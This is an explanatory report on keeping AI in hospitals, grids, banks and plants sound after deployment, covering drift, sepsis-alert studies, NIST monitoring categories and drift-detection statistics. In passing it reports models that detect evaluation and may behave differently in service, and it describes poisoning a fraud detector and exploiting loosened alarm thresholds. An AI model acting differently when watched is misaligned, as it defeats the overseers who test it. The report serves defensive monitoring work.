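# Securing AI in critical infrastructure after deployment: drift, updates, new attacks, monitoring and recovery

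## Why AI in essential services must be watched after deployment

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, transport, hospitals and payments. Operators, the organisations that run these services, have relied on statistical models and automatic control for decades. Many now also run AI systems that learn from data, and they may keep a system for years after approving it. During that time, patients, roads, fraudsters and software all change. Securing AI after deployment means noticing when a system that was sound when approved no longer is, and keeping the service running while fixing the system.

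Simplified examples from different sectors show what can go wrong. A hospital risk alert uses a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results to score the chance that the patient will deteriorate in the next few hours. If the score is too low, a nurse may arrive late; if it is too high too often, staff learn to ignore it. An automated vehicle processes camera and radar signals many times a second to control steering and braking, and a mistake can injure someone before any person has time to step in.

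A bank's fraud detector passes or blocks a card payment based on its amount, time and place. If it passes a fraudulent payment, money is lost to a thief, and if it blocks a genuine one, an honest customer can't pay. An electricity load forecast uses the weather outlook, the calendar and past consumption to predict demand for each hour of the next day. When the forecast is too low, the grid operator has to find expensive power at short notice or, in a bad case, cut some customers off. When it is too high, the operator pays for generation that nobody needs.

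In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that a model that fails at a bank may mean an unneeded fraud alert, while a control system that fails at a utility may mean no power or water. That comparison seems about right for a single error, but it understates the risk at a bank, where the same model scores every payment and a fault in it can block or admit thousands of them in an afternoon.

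A model is the trained mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model together with its data feeds, software, tools, safeguards and users. (A draft from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "AI systems" more broadly, to include even organisations that incorporate AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.) The difference matters when something other than the model changes. If the hospital's laboratory switches its results for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a healthy 1.0 becomes 88, and the alert will score healthy patients as if their kidneys had failed. The model file is still identical to the one that passed its tests, and the supplier could run those tests again with the same result.

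AI used inside an essential service is different from an AI service that has itself become essential. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported on a proposal that the US government formally designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of protecting its models and data centres. By September 2026 the government had not done so, according to SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, an opinion column in favour of the idea. A hospital can be harmed if its alert goes wrong while the supplier's data centre is running normally, or if the data centre goes down while the model is sound. Pendleton and colleagues point out that the two are connected, because power companies are coming to depend on AI, which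 itself depends on power, water and telecommunications.

### Where AI sits in an industrial plant

In a power station or waterworks, AI is used alongside operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published joint guidance on combining the two. They wrote it with the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security vendors contributed. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law.

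The agencies describe a plant with the Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme that groups its systems into levels by their distance from the equipment. Level 0 is the sensors and actuators, such as a generator's vibration sensor and fuel valve. Engineers train models on the data from this level. Level 1 is the local controllers, and some modern ones run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance load. At Level 2, people supervise a single unit or production line from control screens, and a predictive model may warn them of early signs of a fault. Level 3 covers the whole site, and a model there can use archived readings to predict which machines will soon need maintenance. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which handle planning and reporting. The agencies put predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on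 data exported from the plant.

That division makes sense. A predictive model produces a number or a category, and engineers can decide beforehand which values are believable. A language model produces text, usually with some randomness built in, so the same question can get different answers. Sometimes an answer is plausible but false. Office staff can read the text before anything physical happens, but there may be no time for that near the equipment, where a slow answer can be as bad as a wrong one. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

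Even a simple predictive model can cause harm. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. They list the risk of replacing equipment too early, which wastes a part and some labour. If engineers set up the same model to shut the generator down automatically, a false alarm would take a power source off the grid. The agencies warn that where AI acts directly on controls, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They advise limiting such control unless a person is in the loop, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

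Some companies are already going beyond the arrangement in the guidance. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) describes early adopters moving AI into the control loop, and others exploring AI agents (software that takes actions as well as giving answers) in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and he gives no count of these projects, so his account is better evidence that this shift is happening than of how widespread it is.

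Safety and security have different meanings in a plant. The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, which requires equipment to operate correctly so that it does not hurt people or damage property. They use "security" to mean keeping information and information systems confidential, unaltered and available. If a worn sensor feeds a model low readings and the model lets the pressure in a boiler climb, safety has failed without an attacker. Theft of the plant's engineering drawings is a security failure even though it causes no immediate injury. An intruder who falsifies the sensor reading causes both kinds of failure, and control room staff may have no quick way to tell an intruder from a worn sensor.

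### What a test before approval leaves open

Operators and suppliers have good reason to keep relying on the tests they run before using AI systems, but there is much that these tests cannot show. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to controlled test conditions, varying outputs and constant changes in real use.

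If a hospital tests its alert on the records of 10,000 patients, and a dangerous condition affects one patient in 5,000, the test will include only about two patients with that condition. The hospital will learn very little from them about how well the alert handles it. Past records also can't show how nurses will respond to a live alert. Rao and colleagues add that researchers have found some models detecting that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in service.

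Varying outputs are mainly a problem with generative AI, which produces text or other content. A load forecasting model with fixed settings will normally return the same figure for the same inputs. Suppose a language model gives a seriously wrong answer to a certain question once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no error (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If an operator's staff ask it 5,000 times a day, they should expect about five wrong answers.

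A larger test with more patients and more repeated questions would shrink both problems, but it would not cover changes that come after the test. A plant alters its production process or a hospital opens a new ward, and the model receives cases that its makers never had. Using the system also changes the setting. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a danger because the AI missed it. A trial in which experienced staff check every output will not show how the same staff behave after three years of trusting the system.

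### What counts as monitoring

In their report for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, so a yearly audit of a fraud detector and a live dashboard would both count. They cover only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes topics such as how widely an industry has adopted AI. They distinguish six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each one to the hospital alert, using illustrative examples that are not NIST's.

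| Category | Question | What a hospital might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How many of the patients who deteriorated had set off the alert |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | The delay between a blood result and a new score |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often nurses dismiss the alert, and their reasons |
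| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Unauthorised attempts to change records or reach the model |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Whether staff still use it only for the approved purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients fare worse wherever hospitals use it |

The hospital's results might be good in one row and bad in another. An alert can run all year without an outage and still miss the patients it should flag, or it can rank patients well after nurses have stopped looking at it. The last row doesn't quite fit the narrow scope, and participants in NIST's workshops were also asking how to define impact.

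The team drafted the categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and revised them after three workshops in April and May 2025. The review later grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into categories from notes, since nobody recorded the sessions. NIST puts total attendance at over 250, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Compared with the papers, the participants gave relatively more attention to human factors and less to security. These findings are decent evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they don't measure how often deployed systems fail. They also focus more on generative AI than on systems such as load forecasts and fraud detectors.

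*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would write a profile for critical infrastructure, adapting its general framework for managing AI risk to these sectors. The profile is meant to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require of an AI system, and to bridge the definitions that AI, OT and security specialists use. It is also meant to cover old equipment and systems that must fail safely and predictably. The note's examples of trustworthy systems include plant monitoring that someone watches for conditions "outside verified regions of validity", meaning conditions in which nobody has checked that it works. No draft of the profile seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

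### How a sound system goes bad

The most familiar cause of errors after deployment is a change in the data. When households in a region install rooftop solar panels, a model trained on earlier years to forecast grid demand begins to overestimate it on sunny afternoons, even though nobody has changed the model. This is usually called drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between that data and the right answer.

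The model itself may also change. For example, a supplier's update might improve an automated vehicle's braking at night but make the vehicle slightly worse at recognising cyclists. Engineers call this a regression, and the old test results can't reveal it because they came from the previous version of the model.

Attackers may tamper with the material used to build a model, which is called data poisoning. If a bank retrains its fraud detector on customers' reports, a criminal group that can slip in false ones may teach the detector to approve its payments. The damage can be done before a system is approved and discovered only much later. A draft that NIST (2026) released for comment in November classifies attacks on AI partly by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. It uses "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier NIST documents used "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies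 to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to use the new term and gave it the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, so the change does not imply more capable systems.

Attackers change their methods even when the system stays the same. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and found that attackers are using AI to discover vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. Lee describes groups that map how physical processes work in order to disrupt them, and a December 2025 attack on systems that manage renewable energy in Poland. The coalition and Lee both have security policy or services to promote, and neither establishes that the attackers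 targeted an AI component. Officials may not have a good count of AI-powered attacks either. In November 2026, President Trump's AI task force was still discussing how to encourage critical sectors, such as banking, energy and emergency services, to report them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

One could argue, with good reason, that securing AI after deployment calls for nothing new. AI systems are software, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note in a footnote, and operators already know how to control access to software, test updates, fix vulnerabilities and keep backups. Release managers already deal with bad updates, and security teams already deal with better-equipped attackers. The agencies also want operators to fit AI into their existing procedures. Software teams have routinely monitored their systems for years, first under the name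 DevOps and later, for machine learning, MLOps.

Rao and colleagues answer that these tools cover only a small part of what the more advanced AI systems need. For example, a bank's fraud detector can miss a new kind of fraud even though the server is up, responses are quick, every score lies between 0 and 1, and the security team has installed every patch. No line of code is faulty. The bank has to compare the detector's decisions with what turned out to be fraud to find the problem, and it will probably need new data to fix it.

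How much monitoring adds to ordinary maintenance depends on the system. A utility learns the actual demand within hours and can compare it with the forecast every day, so a well-run forecasting team may already do most of the monitoring needed. Monitoring is harder in a hospital because when a nurse acts on an alert and the patient stays well, the record doesn't show whether the alert was false or saved the patient.

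## How changing data makes a fixed model wrong

Drift can make an unchanged model wrong in several ways, and probability notation helps distinguish them.

Let x stand for everything the model receives about a case and y for the outcome it tries to predict. For the hospital alert, x is a patient's readings, and y is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. The joint distribution, P(x, y), is the probability of meeting a patient with those readings and that outcome. It splits in two ways:

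P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The vertical bar means "given". P(x) is how common the readings are, and P(y | x) is the chance that a patient with those readings deteriorates. P(y) is how common deterioration is overall, and P(x | y) describes what the patients with each outcome look like. If L(f(x), y) is the cost of giving the score f(x) to a patient whose outcome is y, the model's average cost is

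Σ P(x) P(y | x) L(f(x), y)

summed over all readings and outcomes. The model f and the cost L stay fixed, so a rise in the average must come from P(x) or P(y | x).

### Kinds of drift

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and so may admit different patients. Suppose the new patients are older, but an 80-year-old with given readings is as likely to deteriorate as before. A model that estimated every patient's risk correctly would still do so. But models tend to be most accurate on the kinds of patient most common in their training data, so if the hospital's model was trained on few 80-year-olds, its average error rises. A heatwave can likewise increase the error of a demand forecasting model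 trained on mild summers.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. If a utility replaces its oldest transformers, failures become rarer, but a transformer that is about to fail still runs hot. In a hospital, a bad flu season may raise the share of patients who deteriorate without changing how they look beforehand. Each patient's correct risk score also changes, because by Bayes' rule P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x). If the share of patients who deteriorate goes from p to q, every patient's odds of deteriorating are multiplied by the same factor, [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]. If the share falls from 10 to 2 per cent, the factor is about 0.18, and a patient the model scores at 50 per cent has a risk of about 16 per cent.

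Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relationship between the readings x and the outcome y, so no single correction factor can fix it. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that made models of heart disease risk less accurate. Rooftop solar panels make grid forecasts less accurate in the same way.

Sometimes only the measurements have changed. The laboratory that switched its units for creatinine is one example, and Finlayson and colleagues list others. A routine update to a hospital's record software can redefine a variable, and a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, changes what a detectable level means. The recorded outcome can also change, as when hospitals documented more sepsis because it was reimbursed differently from other causes of death. Both P(x) and P(y | x) may then change even though the patients themselves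 have not. A conversion formula can fix the creatinine results, but retraining the model on a mixture of old and new units could make it worse.

### The same alert when fewer patients are ill

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom an alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the alert does not flag. Suppose an alert has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and the condition becomes rarer.

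| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80/170 ≈ 47% | 16/114 ≈ 14% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value (PPV). With sensitivity se, specificity sp and prevalence p,

PPV = se × p / [se × p + (1 − sp)(1 − p)]

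The model misses the same fraction of sick patients as before and raises false alarms for the same fraction of healthy ones. But nurses now find a sick patient behind only one in seven alarms, down from almost one in two, so they might well conclude that the model has broken.

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of them. Sensitivity was 62 per cent and specificity 87.6 per cent, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14.5 per cent, or about six false alarms for every correct one.

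The formula always holds, but it predicts the effect of a new prevalence only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among the Boston patients over 69, 7 per cent had sepsis. At the overall sensitivity and specificity, about 27 per cent of alarms in that group would have been right, but only 13.7 per cent were, because specificity among these patients was only 67.8 per cent. Older people without sepsis presumably have abnormal readings for other reasons. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern between hospitals, with worse results where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. A hospital whose patients are getting older should therefore expect P(x | y) to change along with P(y), so correcting for prevalence alone won't be enough.

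### What happened to the sepsis alerts

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), even though it set off alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

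Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mostly to how the outcome was defined. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by predicting what doctors have already noticed. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, agreed that the company's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition. Michigan judged the model against a different definition of sepsis, so the gap isn't evidence of drift over time. But a hospital that doesn't test a model on its own patients at the start may later mistake an error that was there from the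 first day for drift.

The pandemic did bring a sudden change. Finlayson and colleagues report that the same hospital deactivated the alert in April 2020 because of spurious alarms. In their account, COVID-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a change that would count as concept drift. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision, so the account is well informed but not independent.

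In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only about 14 per cent. The rest of the rise must have come from more patients with alarming readings.

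The flagged patients may have been truly at risk. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this was concept drift or a covariate shift towards sicker patients whom the model scored correctly. Switching off the alert was defensible in either case, because many hospitals had designed their response to it for bacterial sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it prospectively on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis,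 compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. The score needed to catch that 60 per cent ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

This is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence of how the new version performs over time, because all four health systems had tuned the model on local records beforehand and the researchers collected their data right after it went live. In Boston, where Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned version, AUROC was 0.86 when they took the highest score for each hospitalisation and 0.62 when they evaluated the predictions hour by hour. A hospital that switches from one method to the other could see AUROC fall or rise sharply even if the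 model's performance had not changed.

Slow drift can have a modest effect on a model's accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* followed sepsis prediction in intensive care over about a decade. When applied to patients from 2017–2019, a model from 2008–2010 missed one more of every 11 patients with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among every 89 without it. These extra errors would noticeably burden a ward, but the model was far from failing.

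### Electricity demand outside past experience

Lockdowns in the spring of 2020 also made electricity forecasts less accurate, by closing offices, schools and many factories within days. The following figures are invented to show how large such errors can be. A model whose forecasts are normally within 2 per cent of actual demand predicts 10,000 megawatts for 8 a.m. on a cool April weekday. With the offices shut, demand is 8,500 megawatts, so the forecast is about 18 per cent too high. The temperature and the calendar are ordinary, so the change is in P(y | x), the distribution of demand for given inputs. If the model also uses the previous day's consumption as an input, its error will shrink within days, but it will then forecast too low when the lockdown ends.

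Extreme weather can give the model inputs outside the range of its training data. Suppose the coldest hour in that data was −5°C, with demand of 12,000 megawatts, and that each further degree of cold adds 300 megawatts because electric backup heaters switch on. At −15°C, demand is 15,000 megawatts. A straight-line model that learned 150 megawatts per degree from milder weather forecasts 13,500, which is 10 per cent too low. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, cannot forecast more than the highest demand in its training data. If that was the 12,000 megawatts at −5°C, its forecast is at least 20 per cent too low, at an hour when spare power stations are likely to be scarce.

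New kinds of demand are easier to handle when the utility knows about them in advance. If a data centre starts drawing 500 megawatts around the clock, an old forecast will be nearly 5 per cent too low in a daytime hour that used to need 10,000 megawatts, and nearly 8 per cent too low in a night hour that used to need 6,000. The utility has to connect the data centre, so it knows about the new load and a planner can add the 500 megawatts by hand. Electric cars arrive one household at a time, and the utility may notice them only because its forecast is a little too low every evening.

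### Ageing without an upheaval

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) examined whether models also get worse when the data show no abrupt, obvious change such as a lockdown or cold snap. The study used 32 datasets covering next-day weather in Basel, delays to patient examinations at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and next-day prices of 11 shares. Each dataset was paired with four standard kinds of model, for 128 combinations.

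For each combination they simulated thousands of deployments. They picked a random date t, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from a random number of days d later. The measure of ageing was the ratio of the mean squared errors,

E(d) = MSE(t + d) / MSE(t)

so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled and the typical error has grown by about 41 per cent. They found degradation in 91 per cent of the combinations. Some models worsened gradually. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Others kept a steady median error while their worst errors grew.

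It is easy to read too much into the 91 per cent figure. Vela and colleagues don't state how much worse a model had to become to count towards it. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover airports or shares. The airports have weather and airlines in common, and the shares have a market in common, so these datasets amount to far fewer than 26 independent tests. Every model predicts a number, whereas a fraud detector or sepsis alert sorts cases into two groups. None of the datasets covers electricity demand, and nobody maintained the models as an operator would.

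They also conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data, which seems too strong. If a share price climbs steadily, a random forest will fall behind for the same reason as in the cold snap. This is ordinary covariate shift, but gradual. Their comparison of models on the same data is more convincing, and it gives an operator a reason to test how a model ages, as well as how accurate it is when new, before choosing it.

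### When a successful alert spoils its own record

A model that works can also change the data, because treating the patients it flags prevents some of the outcomes it predicted. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, and the alert flags 80 of them along with 90 others. If nurses treat everyone flagged and prevent deterioration in half of the 80, the records show 40 patients who deteriorated after an alert and 20 who did so without one. The apparent PPV is 40/170, or 24 per cent, although the true figure is still 47 per cent. Apparent sensitivity falls from 80 to 67 per cent.

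Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, simulated this effect. When the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity came out about 40 per cent below its true value and measured PPV about 65 per cent below. They propose to work out what would have happened without the model. If D is deterioration, A an alert and C the change that the model causes in the overall rate of deterioration, then

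true PPV = P(D | A) − C / P(A)

In the example, the model lowers the rate from 10 to 6 per cent, so C is −0.04. P(A) is 0.17, and 0.235 + 0.04/0.17 recovers the 47 per cent. C is hard to estimate because nobody observes how the patients would have fared without treatment. Ansari and colleagues need a sound estimate of the treatment's effect and have to assume that they have accounted for every factor that influences both treatment and outcome. Their method also covers only one prediction per patient, so it cannot be used for a sepsis score recalculated every 15 minutes.

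Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert prompts those orders, it can help produce the sepsis label that makes the alert count as correct. The researchers acknowledged this risk but thought it was small because sepsis rates had not changed and the new alert had replaced an older one. The Boston hospitals avoided the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from staff.

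Retraining on such records can make a model that only appeared faulty actually faulty. The flagged patients used to have a 47 per cent risk, but the new records show 24 per cent. If the hospital alerts at 30 per cent, a retrained model may stop flagging these patients, so that nurses stop the early treatment and the patients deteriorate again. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* calls such models victims of their own success.

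Vaid and colleagues simulated three versions of the problem, as reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023). A model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after one retraining. A new mortality model lost 8 to 15 per cent when a model for acute kidney injury had been in use before it. When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. The last two results matter because a team that keeps careful records of its own model can still be affected by someone else's. The size of the effect on a real ward depends on how often staff act on the alerts and how well the treatment works, both of which a simulation has to assume.

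### When drift becomes a security weakness

Most drift is no use to an attacker. A demand forecast that runs 3 per cent high after a mild winter costs the utility money, but an outsider can do little with it. Drift becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can find and exploit the error or the way staff respond to it.

Suppose the normal pressure in a power station's pipe is 50 bar, and an anomaly detector raises an alarm when it falls below 48 or rises above 52. As a pump wears, the normal pressure settles at 53, and the alarm sounds all day. An engineer stops the alarm by widening the range to 44–56, but an intruder can now push the pressure down to 45 without being detected. Moving the range to 51–55 would also have stopped the false alarms, and would still have caught the intruder. However, moving the range is safe only if someone has inspected the pump to confirm that wear caused the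 change. Otherwise, an intruder could raise the pressure slowly until the range is moved to include it.

Holiday shopping can make honest customers look suspicious to a bank's fraud model. If the bank raises the score at which it blocks payments from 0.80 to 0.90, it blocks fewer honest customers but also lets through a stolen-card payment that scores 0.85. Fraudsters who test small payments may find the new threshold without knowing why it changed.

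Muting repeated alarms can also weaken detection. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each sepsis alert, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. This drop involved no attacker, but in a plant with the same rule, an intruder could set off a harmless alarm first and do the damage during the silence.

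Switching off a model that raises too many false alarms is also riskier in some services than in others. Michigan's nurses could still examine their patients after the sepsis alert was switched off, but a bank that turns off its fraud detector may have nobody checking most payments. An operator that has to loosen a threshold can at least check beforehand which known attacks the looser setting would miss, and set a date to review the change.

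## Detecting drift before the right answers are known

The surest way to detect drift is to compare a model's outputs with the correct answers, known as ground truth, but operators often learn these late or never. A bank that approves a loan in January may wait a year or more to see whether the borrower keeps paying, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An engineer who replaces a suspect bearing or a nurse who acts on an alert may never learn whether the model was right.

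A diagnosis may take weeks to confirm. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) add in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that hospitals may find it too expensive to pay people to label cases. Programs that extract labels from doctors' notes are cheaper, but a change in the patients can make those labels wrong too. Meanwhile, the operator can watch only the model's inputs x and its scores f(x), which it has the same day.

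### The monitoring loop

An operator first chooses a reference period in which it has reason to think the model worked, then compares recent data with data from that period. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a teaching text on AI that handles personal data, breaks the comparison into four stages. The operator selects the windows of data, describes each one (with a histogram, for example), computes a distance between the descriptions, and adjusts that distance for chance variation. If the result exceeds a threshold, someone investigates and decides what to do.

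The choice of reference period affects which changes are detected. A utility that compares January's electricity demand with July's will find drift every year, so the previous January is a better reference. A bank that compares each month with the one before will catch a sudden change, but it may miss the gradual ageing of its customer base because the difference between consecutive months is small.

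Investigation should begin with mundane explanations, such as a dead sensor or a new unit of measurement. If those don't explain the change, the operator needs some correct labels, though perhaps not many. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) suggested training a second model to tell reference cases from recent ones, then asking experts to label only the cases it most confidently classifies as recent. If the original model gets those right, the change is probably harmless. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases in the sample.

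### Measuring the change

The population stability index (PSI), long popular with lenders, compares the shares of cases that fall into each of several groups:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here e is a group's share in the reference period and a is its share now. Suppose a bank sorts loan applicants by income.

| Income group | Reference share (e) | Recent share (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
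| High | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

The customary alarm level is 0.25, so this bank gets no alarm even though its share of low-income applicants has doubled. If it had combined the middle- and low-income groups, the index for the same applicants would have been only 0.17. The index also misses any movement within a group, and the alarm level doesn't depend on the number of applicants or the consequences of a wrong decision.

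The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no groups. Let F(z) be the share of cases at or below the value z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the reference and recent curves at any value:

Z = max |F_ref(z) − F_recent(z)|

If 60 per cent of a hospital's patients used to have a heart rate of 85 or lower, and now 45 per cent do, Z is at least 0.15. Z barely changes when only a few extreme cases are affected. If 1 per cent of patients suddenly have dangerous readings, Z can't rise by more than 0.01. The test also checks only one variable at a time. If fast heart rates and low blood pressure used to occur in different patients and now occur in the same ones, the test finds no change in either variable, even though those patients are much sicker.

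Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect that change because it compares whole cases. It uses a similarity function κ, which is 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they get further apart:

MMD² = average κ within the reference + average κ within the recent data − 2 × average κ between them

If cases within each window have an average similarity of 0.60, and cases from different windows average 0.55, then the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. To judge whether 0.10 is large, a program shuffles the cases between the two windows hundreds of times and counts how often the shuffled windows produce a value at least as high. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cases, and the test is less able to detect a real change when there are many variables. It also doesn't show which variable changed.

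All of these compare one batch with another. A sequential method updates its result with every new reading and may raise the alarm sooner. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which readings exceed their normal level:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (x_t − μ)/σ − k)

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the reference period, k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h. Suppose a bank tracks the average score its fraud detector gives each day, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. If the average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the alarm sounds after about 10 days. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once in 940 days. Lowering h to 4 brings the alarm two days sooner but increases false alarms to about once in 340 days. With h = 5, a lasting rise of a quarter of a standard deviation takes around 140 days to detect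 because it is smaller than the allowance.

Those figures assume that each day is independent of the last and that the averages follow a bell curve. Fraud comes in waves, so a real bank would see more false alarms. It would also need a second sum to detect a fall in the averages.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) sets its own window length, so the operator doesn't have to. The window grows while the readings are stable, and ADWIN repeatedly compares the older part of the window with the newer part. When their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. It can miss a change that doesn't affect the average, and it tends to be slow to detect gradual drift. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends ADWIN and a method called DDM for raising alerts before ground truth is known. ADWIN can do this because it can track any number, but DDM as originally designed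 tracks the model's error rate, so it needs ground truth.

### Sample size, window length and false alarms

The KS test's result depends strongly on the number of cases. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the gap that sets off an alarm is about 27 percentage points with 50 cases in each window, 14 points with 200 and 2 points with 10,000. A small clinic could therefore miss a drastic change in its patients, while a payments company gets alarms about differences too small to matter. The company would do better to set its threshold by the size of the change it cares about.

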